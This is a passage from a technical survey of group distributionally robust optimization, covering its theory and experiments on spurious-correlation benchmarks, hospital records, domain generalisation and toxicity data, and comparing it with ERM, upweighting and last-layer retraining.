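Zhai and colleagues checked this with a 784-parameter model trained on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They extend the result to very wide, fully connected networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. The proof assumes that the weights on the training examples settle at positive constants, the learning rate is small and training continues indefinitely. The difference between the reweighted network's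 predictions and those of ERM then shrinks to zero as the width grows.

Cross-entropy has no finite minimiser on data that a model can separate perfectly, so the parameters grow forever and only their direction can converge. For linear models, this is the direction with the largest minimum margin, again regardless of the weights. When z is large, the loss is about exp(−z), and giving an example a weight of c has the effect

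c exp(−z) = exp(−(z − log c)).

A tenfold weight is equivalent to reducing the margin by 2.3, which matters less and less as all the margins grow.

The assumption that group DRO's weights converge needs more care with cross-entropy than with squared loss. Cross-entropy can fall as slowly as 1/t after t steps, and the sum of such terms grows without bound. The difference between two groups' accumulated losses might therefore keep growing, so the weights may not converge.

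### What regularisation changes

An ℓ2 penalty adds (μ/2)‖θ − θ_0‖² to the objective, where θ_0 is the starting point. The solution then balances fit against distance from θ_0, and the weights affect that balance. The table shows the result for the two examples above, where each example is its own group, the loss is half the squared error, and θ_0 = 0.

| Penalty μ | Weights on the two examples | Prediction for label 3 | Prediction for label 0 |
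|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any positive weights | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.96 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.98 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.90 | 0.83 |

Changing the weights has little effect with the small penalty and a large effect with the large one, but the large penalty also keeps the model from fitting the data closely. Zhai and colleagues prove a general version of this result for wide networks with squared loss. If the regularised model's training loss stays below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most the order of √ε. Reweighting can therefore make a large difference only if the penalty noticeably worsens the training fit.

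Stopping early is another way to avoid the shared end point. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyses this in a simplified model with common and rare classes, where freely adjustable vectors replace the network's internal features and the loss is squared. If each common class has R times as many examples as each rare one, ERM learns to tell the common classes apart about √R times faster than the rare ones. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make the speeds equal, although weighted training and ERM end at the same solution.

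A small network trained on handwritten digits, with two classes of 100 images and two of 10, showed a similar pattern. Under ERM, the network separated the common classes by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With class weights inversely proportional to class size, it improved on all four at a similar pace by step 70. The analysis uses fixed weights and rare classes, so it supports early stopping for group DRO only by analogy.

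Changing the model or the loss can also make the loss weights matter. Retraining only a network's last layer may leave too few parameters for a perfect fit, in which case the loss weights affect the solution even without a penalty. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose them in that setting. For models that do fit perfectly, Zhai and colleagues point to losses that fall like 1/z^a in the margin z, instead of exponentially. Multiplying such a loss by c is equivalent to dividing the margin by c^(1/a). This change is proportional to the margin, so it does not fade as margins grow.

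*Contextures* (2025) repeats a conclusion that is too strong as a statement about practice, namely that reweighting cannot improve on ERM because the resulting models are too similar. The theorems concern linear models and networks so wide that their internal features hardly change, all trained without early stopping. The Waterbirds result of 76.9% against 60.0% shows that training real networks can produce different models even when both fit the training data.

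### Estimating the robust parameters

*Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how accurately a sample determines the robust solution when the model is small enough for that solution to be unique. It considers logistic regression with two or more classes, using labelled data from several sources, such as hospitals, and unlabelled inputs from the place where the model will be used.

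Their adversary mixes the sources' probabilities of each label given the input, but keeps the target's distribution of inputs. This is the same as group DRO only if every source has the same input distribution as the target. The Waterbirds groups do not meet this condition because they differ in both bird and background.

The estimated parameters approach the true robust parameters at a rate of √(d/n), where d is now the number of input variables and n is the size of the smallest source. This is the usual rate for logistic regression on one dataset. A more direct argument gives only (d/n)^(1/4), because the objective is linear in the adversary's weights and small errors in the data can move the best weights a long way. Quadrupling the data halves the error at the faster rate but reduces it by only 29% at the slower one. Guo and colleagues prove the faster rate by approximating the problem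 with a quadratic one whose best weights are stable. Their proof also requires the sources to differ enough, and the bound worsens as they become more alike.

Confidence intervals are harder because standard ones assume that the estimate is roughly normally distributed. This assumption can fail when a source's true weight is zero. In the two-group example, the robust solution is θ = (1 + c)/2 when the constant c in group 2's loss is between 0 and 1, and θ = 1 for larger c. If c is exactly 1 and we estimate it with a normal error of standard deviation 0.1, half of the estimates of θ equal 1 and the rest lie below it, so their distribution is far from normal. Their average is 0.98.

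Nearly identical sources cause a different problem. Almost any mixture of them is close to the worst case, so the estimated weights can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues observed both problems in simulations with two sources of 400 examples each. The bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on resampled data, is also unreliable in such cases.

If the weights were known, the problem would be an ordinary minimisation with a roughly normal estimate. The method therefore randomly perturbs the estimated source statistics, typically 500 or 1,000 times, and computes the best weights for each version. After discarding extreme perturbations, it calculates a standard interval for each remaining set of weights and takes the union of these intervals. With enough perturbations, at least one set of weights is very close to the true one, so the union covers the true parameter with at least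 the intended probability. The union's length shrinks like 1/√n if the sources are different enough.

For two classes, two sources and 20 input variables, halving the theorem's bound on the remaining error in the weights requires 2⁴⁰ times as many perturbations, about a trillion. The theorem therefore does not explain the good coverage found in experiments with only 500 or 1,000 perturbations.

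## Experiments with known spurious correlations

How much group DRO helps a real network depends on how long the network trains and how well it generalises from small groups, so theory does not settle the question. Most experiments use datasets whose misleading attribute the researchers know in advance. Sagawa and colleagues set the pattern by fine-tuning ResNet-50, a pretrained image-recognition network, on the photograph datasets Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a pretrained language model, on MultiNLI.

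### With and without strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues trained the networks under up to three regimes per dataset. Training to convergence used standard settings and lasted 300 epochs (passes through the data) on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. The strong-penalty regime raised the ℓ2 penalty coefficient from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Early stopping ended training after one epoch on Waterbirds and CelebA and after three on MultiNLI.

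| Dataset | Regime | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Converged | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | Converged | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
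| MultiNLI | Converged | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

On CelebA and MultiNLI, the two methods had almost the same worst-group accuracy after converging, as expected when every training loss is close to zero.

A strongly regularised network cannot fit every example, and ERM then makes most of its errors in small groups. With the strong penalty on CelebA, ERM correctly classified only 40.4% of the training images in its worst group, compared with 93.4% for group DRO. The penalty also kept test accuracy fairly close to training accuracy, so most of this advantage carried over to new photographs. For BERT, however, seven penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10 gave worst-group accuracy similar to or worse than no penalty.

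Comparing group DRO with ERM under the same regularisation overstates the benefit on the image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, because regularisation lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on both. With early stopping, ERM trained on Waterbirds for one epoch, or 38 steps, and then classified only 7.1% of its worst training group correctly. Compared with the best ERM result for each dataset, group DRO with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy was lower than in those ERM runs by 4.1, 3.0 and 1.4 points, respectively.

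The converged Waterbirds result is harder to explain, because group DRO did 16.9 points better than ERM on the worst group. The limited size of the test set cannot account for this gap, which is more than six standard errors even for a group of 642 photographs. The group weights may have influenced which solution the network reached, and variation between training runs may also have contributed. Published worst-group accuracies for ERM on Waterbirds range from about 60% to 75%, and this run is at the low end.

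### Comparison with upweighting

A simpler way to help small groups is to draw every group equally often and otherwise train as usual. Sagawa and colleagues compared this upweighting with ERM and group DRO. They tuned the penalty and stopping epoch for all three by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The margins below are standard errors that account for the size of the test set but not for variation between training runs.

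| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO | Group DRO minus upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% ± 1.9 | 88.0% ± 1.3 | 91.4% ± 1.1 | 3.4 points (2.0 standard errors) |
| CelebA | 47.8% ± 3.7 | 83.3% ± 2.8 | 88.9% ± 2.3 | 5.6 points (1.5 standard errors) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% ± 1.6 | 64.8% ± 1.6 | 77.7% ± 1.4 | 12.9 points (6.1 standard errors) |

On the photographs, most of the improvement over ERM comes from giving small groups more weight, whether or not the weights adapt. Group DRO also had a larger hyperparameter search, which covered five non-zero size adjustments as well as the three penalty strengths available to every method. Without the adjustment, its Waterbirds results in the first table were 84.6% and 86.0%, both below the 88.0% for upweighting. Those runs had less tuning, so they do not prove that the adjustment explains group DRO's lead over upweighting. However,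 the comparison between the two methods does not isolate the effect of adaptive weights.

The MultiNLI gap cannot come from the size adjustment, because Sagawa and colleagues did not use it there. They suggest that upweighting emphasises the rare group too much and the others too little. With equal sampling, each pair in the smallest MultiNLI group appears about 23 times per epoch. This repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because examples in the smallest group repeat about 21 times in Waterbirds and 29 times in CelebA, and upweighting worked well on both.

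The image networks could use a strong penalty, which limits how well they memorise repeated examples, while BERT had only early stopping. Group size may also be a poorer guide to difficulty in MultiNLI, where telling neutral pairs from entailed ones can be hard with or without a negation word. Equal sampling takes one-sixth of the draws from each group, even groups the network has already learned, whereas group DRO can move weight to groups that still have high losses. The experiment does not show which difference matters more.

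### Balancing the data or retraining the last layer

Idrissi and colleagues argue that balancing the data is enough to compete with more elaborate methods. One can either sample the groups equally often or discard examples until every group is the size of the smallest. Discarding leaves 224 of the 4,795 training photographs in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA, so each epoch takes less than a twentieth of the time. Neither method requires updating group weights or choosing a step size η_q.

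Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson went further in 2022 with deep feature reweighting (DFR), which changes only the last layer of a network:

1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Retrain the last layer on a set with equally many examples from each group, preferably ones the network has not seen.

Delzer and Bender explain that the earlier layers of an ERM network may already detect the bird as well as the background, while the last layer relies too much on the background. If so, a small balanced dataset is enough to correct the last layer.

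DFR's published worst-group accuracies are about as high as group DRO's. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, list DFR at 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. However, DFR usually retrains on validation images, which group DRO uses only for tuning. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds over land, more than twice as many as the training set, so DFR's small lead on Waterbirds may come from extra data.

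Luo and colleagues ran a simplified version of DFR that retrained once on a single balanced subset. It reached 89.7% on Waterbirds but only 62.8% on CelebA. They attribute the poor CelebA result partly to which images happened to be in the subset. Standard DFR draws several subsets and adds a penalty that favours sparse weights.

A third competing method fixes the weight of each training image before training. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) give more weight to images that resemble validation images of the same class from selected groups, mainly the rare ones. One run of weighted ERM then reached 90.9% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, compared with 90.6% and 89.3% for group DRO in their table. Waterbirds over land received about 10 times the uniform weight on average, whereas exact balancing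 would require 21 times. A wide range of fixed weights therefore seems to work on Waterbirds, though these weights also vary within groups.

These results suggest that adaptive weights are unnecessary when one model can do well on every group and the main problem is that some groups are rare. Adaptive weights should matter more when reducing one group's loss raises another's and a group's size is a poor predictor of its difficulty, as in the two-group example. Of the three standard datasets, only MultiNLI shows a clear advantage for group DRO over upweighting. The competing methods all still use group labels at some stage, so their success is not evidence against the value of knowing the groups.

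### Benchmark tables from 2026

Papers from 2026 still compare their methods with group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) state in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* that they did not retrain group DRO on any dataset. Luo and colleagues also took their baseline figures for these two datasets from earlier papers.

| Table | Group DRO, Waterbirds | Group DRO, CelebA | DFR, Waterbirds | DFR, CelebA |
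|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues (original runs) | 91.4% | 88.9% | none | none |
| Garg and colleagues (copied) | 90.7% | 89.3% | 92.1% | 86.9% |
| Jo and colleagues | 90.6% | 89.3% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Luo and colleagues (copied) | 89.9% | 88.9% | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Garg and colleagues credit their group DRO figures to Sagawa and colleagues, whose own tuned results differ slightly. Luo and colleagues credit the original papers, but their Waterbirds figure is 1.5 points below the original. Copied figures add no independent evidence, so the agreement between these tables does little to show whether the results replicate. The DFR figures from Jo and colleagues are for a variant that retrains on training images, which may explain the lower CelebA result.

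Many newer methods reach between 88% and 93% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, gaps of one or two points are within the standard error. The tables therefore support the claim that group DRO remains competitive, but they are not precise enough to rank the best methods.

Training time depends more on the rest of the training procedure than on the loss. Garg and colleagues timed several methods, not including group DRO, on a single H100 processor. DFR took 20 minutes on Waterbirds and 148 minutes on CelebA, almost all of it for the initial ERM training. *Just Train Twice* took 567 minutes on Waterbirds because it used 50 copies of each example that its first model got wrong.

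### A fresh test with very small groups

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published new runs of group DRO and DFR under much harder conditions. In most settings they used 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight training and two validation images in each rare group. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, from random initial parameters. Each correction method then started from the same ERM-trained network.

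Four of the five datasets had a symmetric version, in which each class had a rare group with 1% of the images, and an asymmetric version, in which only one class did. In Squares, the misleading attribute was the brightness of the background behind a coloured square; in Smiling, the opacity of a watermark on photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces; in Blond, gender in CelebA; and in Camelyon17, the hospital that supplied a tissue image. In the fifth dataset, Follicles, a set of 1,507 microscope images, the size of an ovarian follicle was naturally correlated with its stage of growth.

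| Setting | ERM | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 78.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 84.4% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 67.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
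| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Mean | 22.3% | 35.8% | 48.4% | 63.4% |

Group DRO had a higher worst-group accuracy than DFR in seven of the nine settings. The differences on Blond are too small to be meaningful, since the rare group has only 165 test images, but in several other settings the differences exceed 25 points. DFR could change only the last layer, and outside Follicles it had just 32 balanced images, which the network had usually already learned to classify perfectly. The loss on these images was therefore almost zero, which left DFR little to correct. Group DRO also started from networks that had fitted their training images, so both methods were at a disadvantage compared with their usual setup.

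The last column shows counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which edits an image until the network's prediction changes. An expert then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it has not, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. CFKD did best on average without group labels, but its expert was a classifier that Delzer and Bender had trained on balanced data, so CFKD had information that the other methods lacked.

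DFR usually converged within a few epochs, while group DRO often needed several hundred and sometimes more than a thousand. The datasets were small, so even the longest runs took less than two hours.

A rare group with two validation images can only have a validation accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, so choosing the best epoch is partly luck. This may be why group DRO scored 4.8% on the symmetric Smiling data but 42.7% on the asymmetric version. Delzer and Bender also trained only one initial network per setting, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single row.

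### Limits of the standard design

The standard benchmarks give every method the group labels for a fairly large validation set. Methods that train without group labels rely heavily on these for tuning. In the figures that Luo and colleagues collected, *Just Train Twice* had a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on CelebA when tuned with validation group labels and 40.6% when tuned without them. Group DRO could set aside part of its labelled training data for tuning, but a fifth of the waterbirds over land would be only 11 photographs.

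Most of these datasets have only four or six groups, but a version of the MNIST handwritten digits has 25, from five classes and five colours. Each class has its own colour in 99.5% of the training images, and the 20 groups with mismatched colours average about 13 images each. Garg and colleagues list copied results in which the worst-group accuracy is 0% for ERM and 78.5% for group DRO. Group DRO can therefore work with 25 groups, at least when the images are simple.

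However, a known correlation does not always harm ERM. In a set of skin photographs, coloured patches appear mainly beside benign lesions. Garg and colleagues list earlier results on these photographs, measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. On images without patches, group DRO scored 0.923 and ERM scored 0.922. Over all images, group DRO scored 0.933, which was worse than ERM's 0.957.

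The networks, ResNet-50 and BERT, also date from the 2010s, and the 2026 comparisons on Waterbirds and CelebA still use ResNet-50. A newer network with better pretrained features might rely less on the background, leaving less for group DRO to correct. It might also fit small groups more easily, making regularisation more important. These experiments cannot show which effect would be larger.

### Wrong groups and inferred groups

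Group DRO can tolerate some errors in the choice of attribute. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the strong-penalty experiment on CelebA, replacing gender with lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, to make 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick is closely related to gender in these photographs, so the test does not show how well group DRO works when none of the chosen attributes is related to the spurious one.

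Wrong class labels do more damage. Jo and colleagues report how worst-group accuracy falls as more of the training labels are flipped at random:

| Share of labels flipped | Group DRO, Waterbirds | Group DRO, CelebA | Jo and colleagues' weights, Waterbirds | Jo and colleagues' weights, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 89.3% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 66.9% | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 59.5% | 87.9% | 82.8% |
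| 30% | 52.2% | 54.8% | 85.3% | 78.2% |

The group sizes may partly explain the steep fall. Flipping 10% of the Waterbirds labels mislabels about 350 landbirds over land as waterbirds, while only about 50 real waterbirds over land keep their label. If the groups are defined by the noisy labels, seven in eight photographs in the waterbirds-over-land group show landbirds, and group DRO gives the group more weight because its loss is high. The method of Jo and colleagues resists this because it compares images with a validation set whose labels are correct.

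If the training set has no group labels, an algorithm can try to infer the groups and then apply group DRO. A validation set with group labels helps considerably. The table from Jo and colleagues includes two methods of this kind, SSA and GIC. SSA reaches 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA, while GIC reaches 86.3% and 89.4%. On CelebA, both are as good as group DRO with the true groups.

Without group labels, the results vary more between datasets. GEORGE clusters the internal features of an ERM network and trains with group DRO on the clusters. Garg and colleagues list its worst-group accuracies as 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA, well below those of group DRO with the true groups. On the coloured digits it reaches 76.4%, close to the 78.5% that group DRO reaches with the true groups, perhaps because colour is easier to separate than gender.

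Other methods use inferred groups differently. Garg and colleagues train separate output branches for easy and hard examples, without group labels, and reach 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. Luo and colleagues cluster images using features from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, then generate new images for the small clusters. They retrain the last layer on a balanced generated set and reach 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA.

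Delzer and Bender tried to infer the groups from heatmaps of the pixels that influenced the network's answers. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so they outlined clusters by hand, but this also failed in four of the nine settings. On the CelebA hair task, the images tended to cluster by background colour instead of gender. With the inferred groups, group DRO lost only 1.3 points on the symmetric Squares data, where those groups were nearly perfect. On the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, many of the inferred labels were wrong, and group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 75.6% to 38.6%, below the uncorrected network's 42.1%.

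## Comparisons on naturally occurring groups

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds with misleading backgrounds, so they know why waterbirds on land backgrounds have a high loss. The cause is harder to identify when a model does badly on one hospital, age group or data source, or on comments that mention a certain religion. Nobody added a false cue to these groups or chose them because one cue dominates, and a high loss can have several causes at once.

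In Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, each group combines a label with an attribute, so the exceptions to the misleading rule have their own groups. Many comparisons on natural groups also define groups by the attribute alone, so a group might be all the patients at one hospital, whatever their outcomes. Group DRO can then give more weight to that hospital as a whole, but not specifically to the exceptions within it.

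### Patient groups in hospital records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, used three databases of electronic health records to test whether worst-case methods improve predictions for patients. For 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals, the models predicted at admission whether the patient would die in hospital, stay at least seven days, or return within 30 days of discharge. For two intensive-care databases, with 21,139 and 30,680 patients, the models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. The researchers grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time.

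Pfohl and colleagues compared a baseline of ERM on all patients with separate models for each group, training on batches with equal numbers from every group, and ERM with the stopping point and settings chosen by worst-group performance. They also tried five versions of group DRO. These were the plain method, two with size adjustments (one favouring small groups and the other large ones), one that adjusted for how common the outcome was in each group, and one that updated the group weights using each group's AUC (area under the ROC curve), which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk.

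With few exceptions, no method beat ERM overall, on the worst group or on any single group. Pfohl and colleagues don't give the total number of exceptions, but they describe those for deaths at Stanford, where there were 13 groups. Group DRO improved one result, reducing the calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed risk) by 0.0037, from 0.0068, among patients aged 75 to 90. Separate models improved calibration in the two youngest groups, and equal batches improved it for Black patients. Choosing the ERM model by worst-group AUC raised the AUC by 0.007 for women and by 0.013 for patients in the "other" race category.

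Pfohl and colleagues measured AUC, calibration error and loss for 13 groups, which gives 39 comparisons per method. Even if a method made no difference, 95% confidence intervals would show about one improvement by chance, so group DRO's single improvement is weak evidence that it helps. On readmission, no method improved on ERM, and in intensive care ERM was best throughout. For length of stay, some versions of group DRO improved overall calibration but not the loss.

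When patients were grouped by age, group DRO made predictions of death at Stanford worse, particularly for younger patients. The table suggests why. Its fourth column, calculated from the published death rates, gives the cross-entropy loss from predicting the group's own rate for every patient in it.

| Age | Patients | Death rate | Loss from predicting the death rate | AUC under ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
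| 18–29 | 24,638 | 0.7% | 0.041 | 0.73 |
| 30–44 | 47,177 | 0.6% | 0.037 | 0.89 |
| 45–54 | 28,847 | 1.8% | 0.090 | 0.82 |
| 55–64 | 37,717 | 2.5% | 0.117 | 0.82 |
| 65–74 | 38,555 | 2.9% | 0.132 | 0.79 |
| 75–89 | 35,206 | 4.1% | 0.170 | 0.73 |

When deaths are rare, the loss is low however poorly the model ranks patients. The youngest and oldest groups have the same AUC, but the loss in the fourth column is four times as high for the oldest group, so group DRO would tend to concentrate on it. Pfohl and colleagues found that groups with higher death rates mostly had higher actual losses, and that the order of the losses was essentially unrelated to the order of the AUCs. The version of group DRO that subtracts the loss in the fourth column did the least harm, but like the others it did not beat ERM.

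The comparison may understate what group DRO can do. Pfohl and colleagues trained it with the learning rate, network size and dropout (a form of regularisation) that had worked best for ERM, and tuned only the sampling, the stopping rule and the settings specific to group DRO. Small numbers of deaths also limit the precision. The youngest group had about 170 deaths, about a quarter of them in the test set, and the 95% interval for its AUC runs from 0.64 to 0.80, so a small improvement could easily go unnoticed.

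### Groups never seen in training

The patient groups appear in both the training and the test data, so the guarantee of the min-max objective still applies if only their proportions change. But patients at a new hospital are generally not a mixture of those at the training hospitals, and when they are not, a low worst-group loss in training does not bound the loss at the new hospital.

Two benchmark collections from 2020 include tests of this harder case. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. It contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains, such as photographs from different collections. Two of the seven use artificially coloured or rotated digits. They trained on all domains but one and tested on the one left out. They tried 20 random settings for each of nine algorithms, including group DRO with domains as groups,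 and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

They concluded that carefully implemented ERM performed as well as the best methods available. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, their ERM reached 77.4%, compared with 75.9% for the best earlier result they list. They attribute the strength of ERM to modern networks and data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) gives DomainBed results on VLCS for each collection left out of training:

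| Collection left out | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| LabelMe | 64.3% | 63.4% |
| SUN09 | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| VOC2007 | 74.6% | 76.7% |
| Average | 77.5% | 76.7% |

Only the gap on SUN09 is large compared with its standard error, and it favours ERM. The hardest training collection may not resemble the new one, so giving it extra weight may not help. Choosing settings by average accuracy on the training domains, rather than by accuracy on the worst one, may also have favoured ERM slightly.

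The other collection, *WILDS* (2020), includes a task of finding wheat heads in photographs of fields. Group DRO, with each photography session as a group, did worse than ERM. This was a weak test of group DRO because it was run with the hyperparameters chosen for ERM. Accuracy also varied widely between sessions, perhaps because some were harder than others.

### When the link between source and label changes

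A source can stay in the data while its relation to the label changes. For example, a hospital might first supply notes from patients chosen because doctors suspected drug abuse, and later supply ordinary notes. A model that has learned to recognise the hospital's style would then predict drug abuse too often. Tan, Sheng and colleagues call this provenance shift and compare 18 training methods for BERT under it in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026).

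They used data from real sources but set the strength of the correlation between source and label themselves. They selected examples so that 80% from one source and 20% from the other had the positive label, then reversed these shares in the test set. They did the same with attributes such as the patient's sex. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the reversed test sets.

| Dataset | Source or attribute | ERM | Group DRO | Downsampling |
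|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | Institution | 83% | 84% | 87% |
| Death in hospital | Route of admission | 37% | 36% | 47% |
| Hate speech | Synthetic text or forum posts | 51% | 50% | 61% |
| Death in hospital | Sex | 28% | 28% | 51% |
| MultiNLI, entailed or not | Fiction or other genre | 36% | 35% | 63% |
| CivilComments, toxic or not | Mention of Black people | 51% | 52% | 72% |

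Group DRO never differed from ERM by more than a point, while downsampling, which discards examples until source and label are unrelated, helped every time. The choice of groups can explain this, because Tan and colleagues gave group DRO two groups, one per source. A model that predicts the more common label for each source is right on 80% of the training examples in both groups, so the weights have no difference between groups to correct. The same model is right on only 20% of the reversed test set.

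No mixture of the two training sources has the reversed correlation, so group DRO's guarantee does not cover the test set. If the groups were instead the four combinations of source and label, the test set would be a mixture of the training groups. The source-only model would be wrong on every example in two of the four, and group DRO would give those two groups more weight. Downsampling used the source and label combinations, while group DRO used only the sources, so the table does not fairly compare adaptive weights with balanced data.

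### Online comments and incomes

CivilComments, also part of WILDS, consists of comments on online articles, and the task is to decide whether each one is toxic. Following common practice, Jo and colleagues combine eight identities, such as "female", "Muslim" and "black", with the two labels to make 16 groups. These groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

| Method | Group labels used | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
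|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 58.6% | 92.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 69.0% | 89.9% |
| DFR, on training data | Training and validation | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| LISA | Training and validation | 72.6% | 89.2% |
| *Just Train Twice* | Validation | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Jo and colleagues' weights | Validation | 71.0% | 89.9% |
| LEIA | Validation | 72.9% | 90.9% |

Here group DRO gains 10.4 points on the worst group and loses 2.2 on average. Several methods do at least as well, including some without group labels for the training data. (LISA trains on blends of pairs of examples, and LEIA uses low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a trained model through relatively few extra parameters.)

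The 10-point gain contrasts with the 1-point difference that Tan and colleagues found on the same collection of comments. Their training set was much smaller and had an artificial correlation, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the choice of groups probably also contributes to the difference. When groups are defined partly by label, group DRO can correct a model that misses toxic comments about one identity or wrongly flags harmless ones. Part of the gain may come from a different balance between toxic and non-toxic comments, and the table does not separate this effect from better treatment of identities.

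Konti and colleagues divided the Adult income data into six groups, using three race categories and two income levels split at $50,000. They changed the mix of education levels between training and test data. Replacing ERM with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 8% to 56% and average accuracy over the six groups from 55% to 70%.

ERM's accuracy was close to 100% on its best group and 55% on average, which is about what one would expect from a model that predicts a low income for nearly everyone. Such a model would be right about almost everyone in the three low-income groups and wrong about most people in the three high-income groups. Lowering the threshold at which the ERM model predicts a high income might therefore have achieved some of the gain without group DRO, but Konti and colleagues did not test this.

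When the education mix of the test data was varied more widely, which changes the makeup of each group, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was only about 40% to 45%. The paper's own method, which is designed for such shifts, stayed between 60% and 63%.

### What decides whether group DRO helps

Group DRO can help most when improving a shared model for one group makes it worse for another. In the Stanford data, the inputs included age, sex, race and ethnicity, so a flexible network could learn a different rule for each group. Training a separate model for each group tests for such a tradeoff, because each model only has to fit its own group. The separate models rarely beat the shared model, which suggests that there was little tradeoff between groups. The test is imperfect because separate models can't learn from patients in other groups.

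When the groups are defined partly by the label, even a very flexible model may have to trade errors in one group for errors in another. Two people with the same job, education and working hours can have incomes on opposite sides of $50,000, and a model given only these facts must be wrong about one of them. ERM predicts the more common label in such cases, while group DRO can predict the rarer one. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

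Extra weight does not always help small groups. In the Adult data, group DRO greatly raised worst-group accuracy even though the high-income groups for Black people and for other races each had only about 500 members, probably because ERM had fit high-income examples poorly. In the hospital data, neither size adjustment produced a consistent gain. Pfohl and colleagues suggest improving predictions for a particular group by collecting data on more of its patients or taking better measurements of them.

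Label noise is harder to judge because nobody knows its rate in each natural group. Hospitals record deaths reliably, but a patient who returns to a different hospital may be recorded as not readmitted. Toxicity labels depend on the annotators' judgement. If such errors are more common in one group, group DRO can overweight that group, as with the deliberately flipped labels.

These comparisons can show whether group DRO helped on a particular dataset, but not why. A group may have a high loss because it is small, noisy or hard to predict, or because the model relies on a shortcut that works poorly for that group, and often several of these causes apply. To separate them, researchers would have to change one at a time in real data, for instance by removing patients from one hospital while keeping everything else fixed. Tan and colleagues did this for the correlation between source and label,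 but none of these studies did it for group size or label noise on natural groups.

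## Experiments in language-model training

Developers of language models often have group labels without extra annotation, because they know which source a text came from or which task a prompt belongs to. But each stage of training has its own loss, which may be a poor measure of how well the model performs on a group. Group DRO sets the group weights from that loss, so it can give more weight to the wrong group when the measure is poor.

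### Choosing the pretraining mixture with DoReMi

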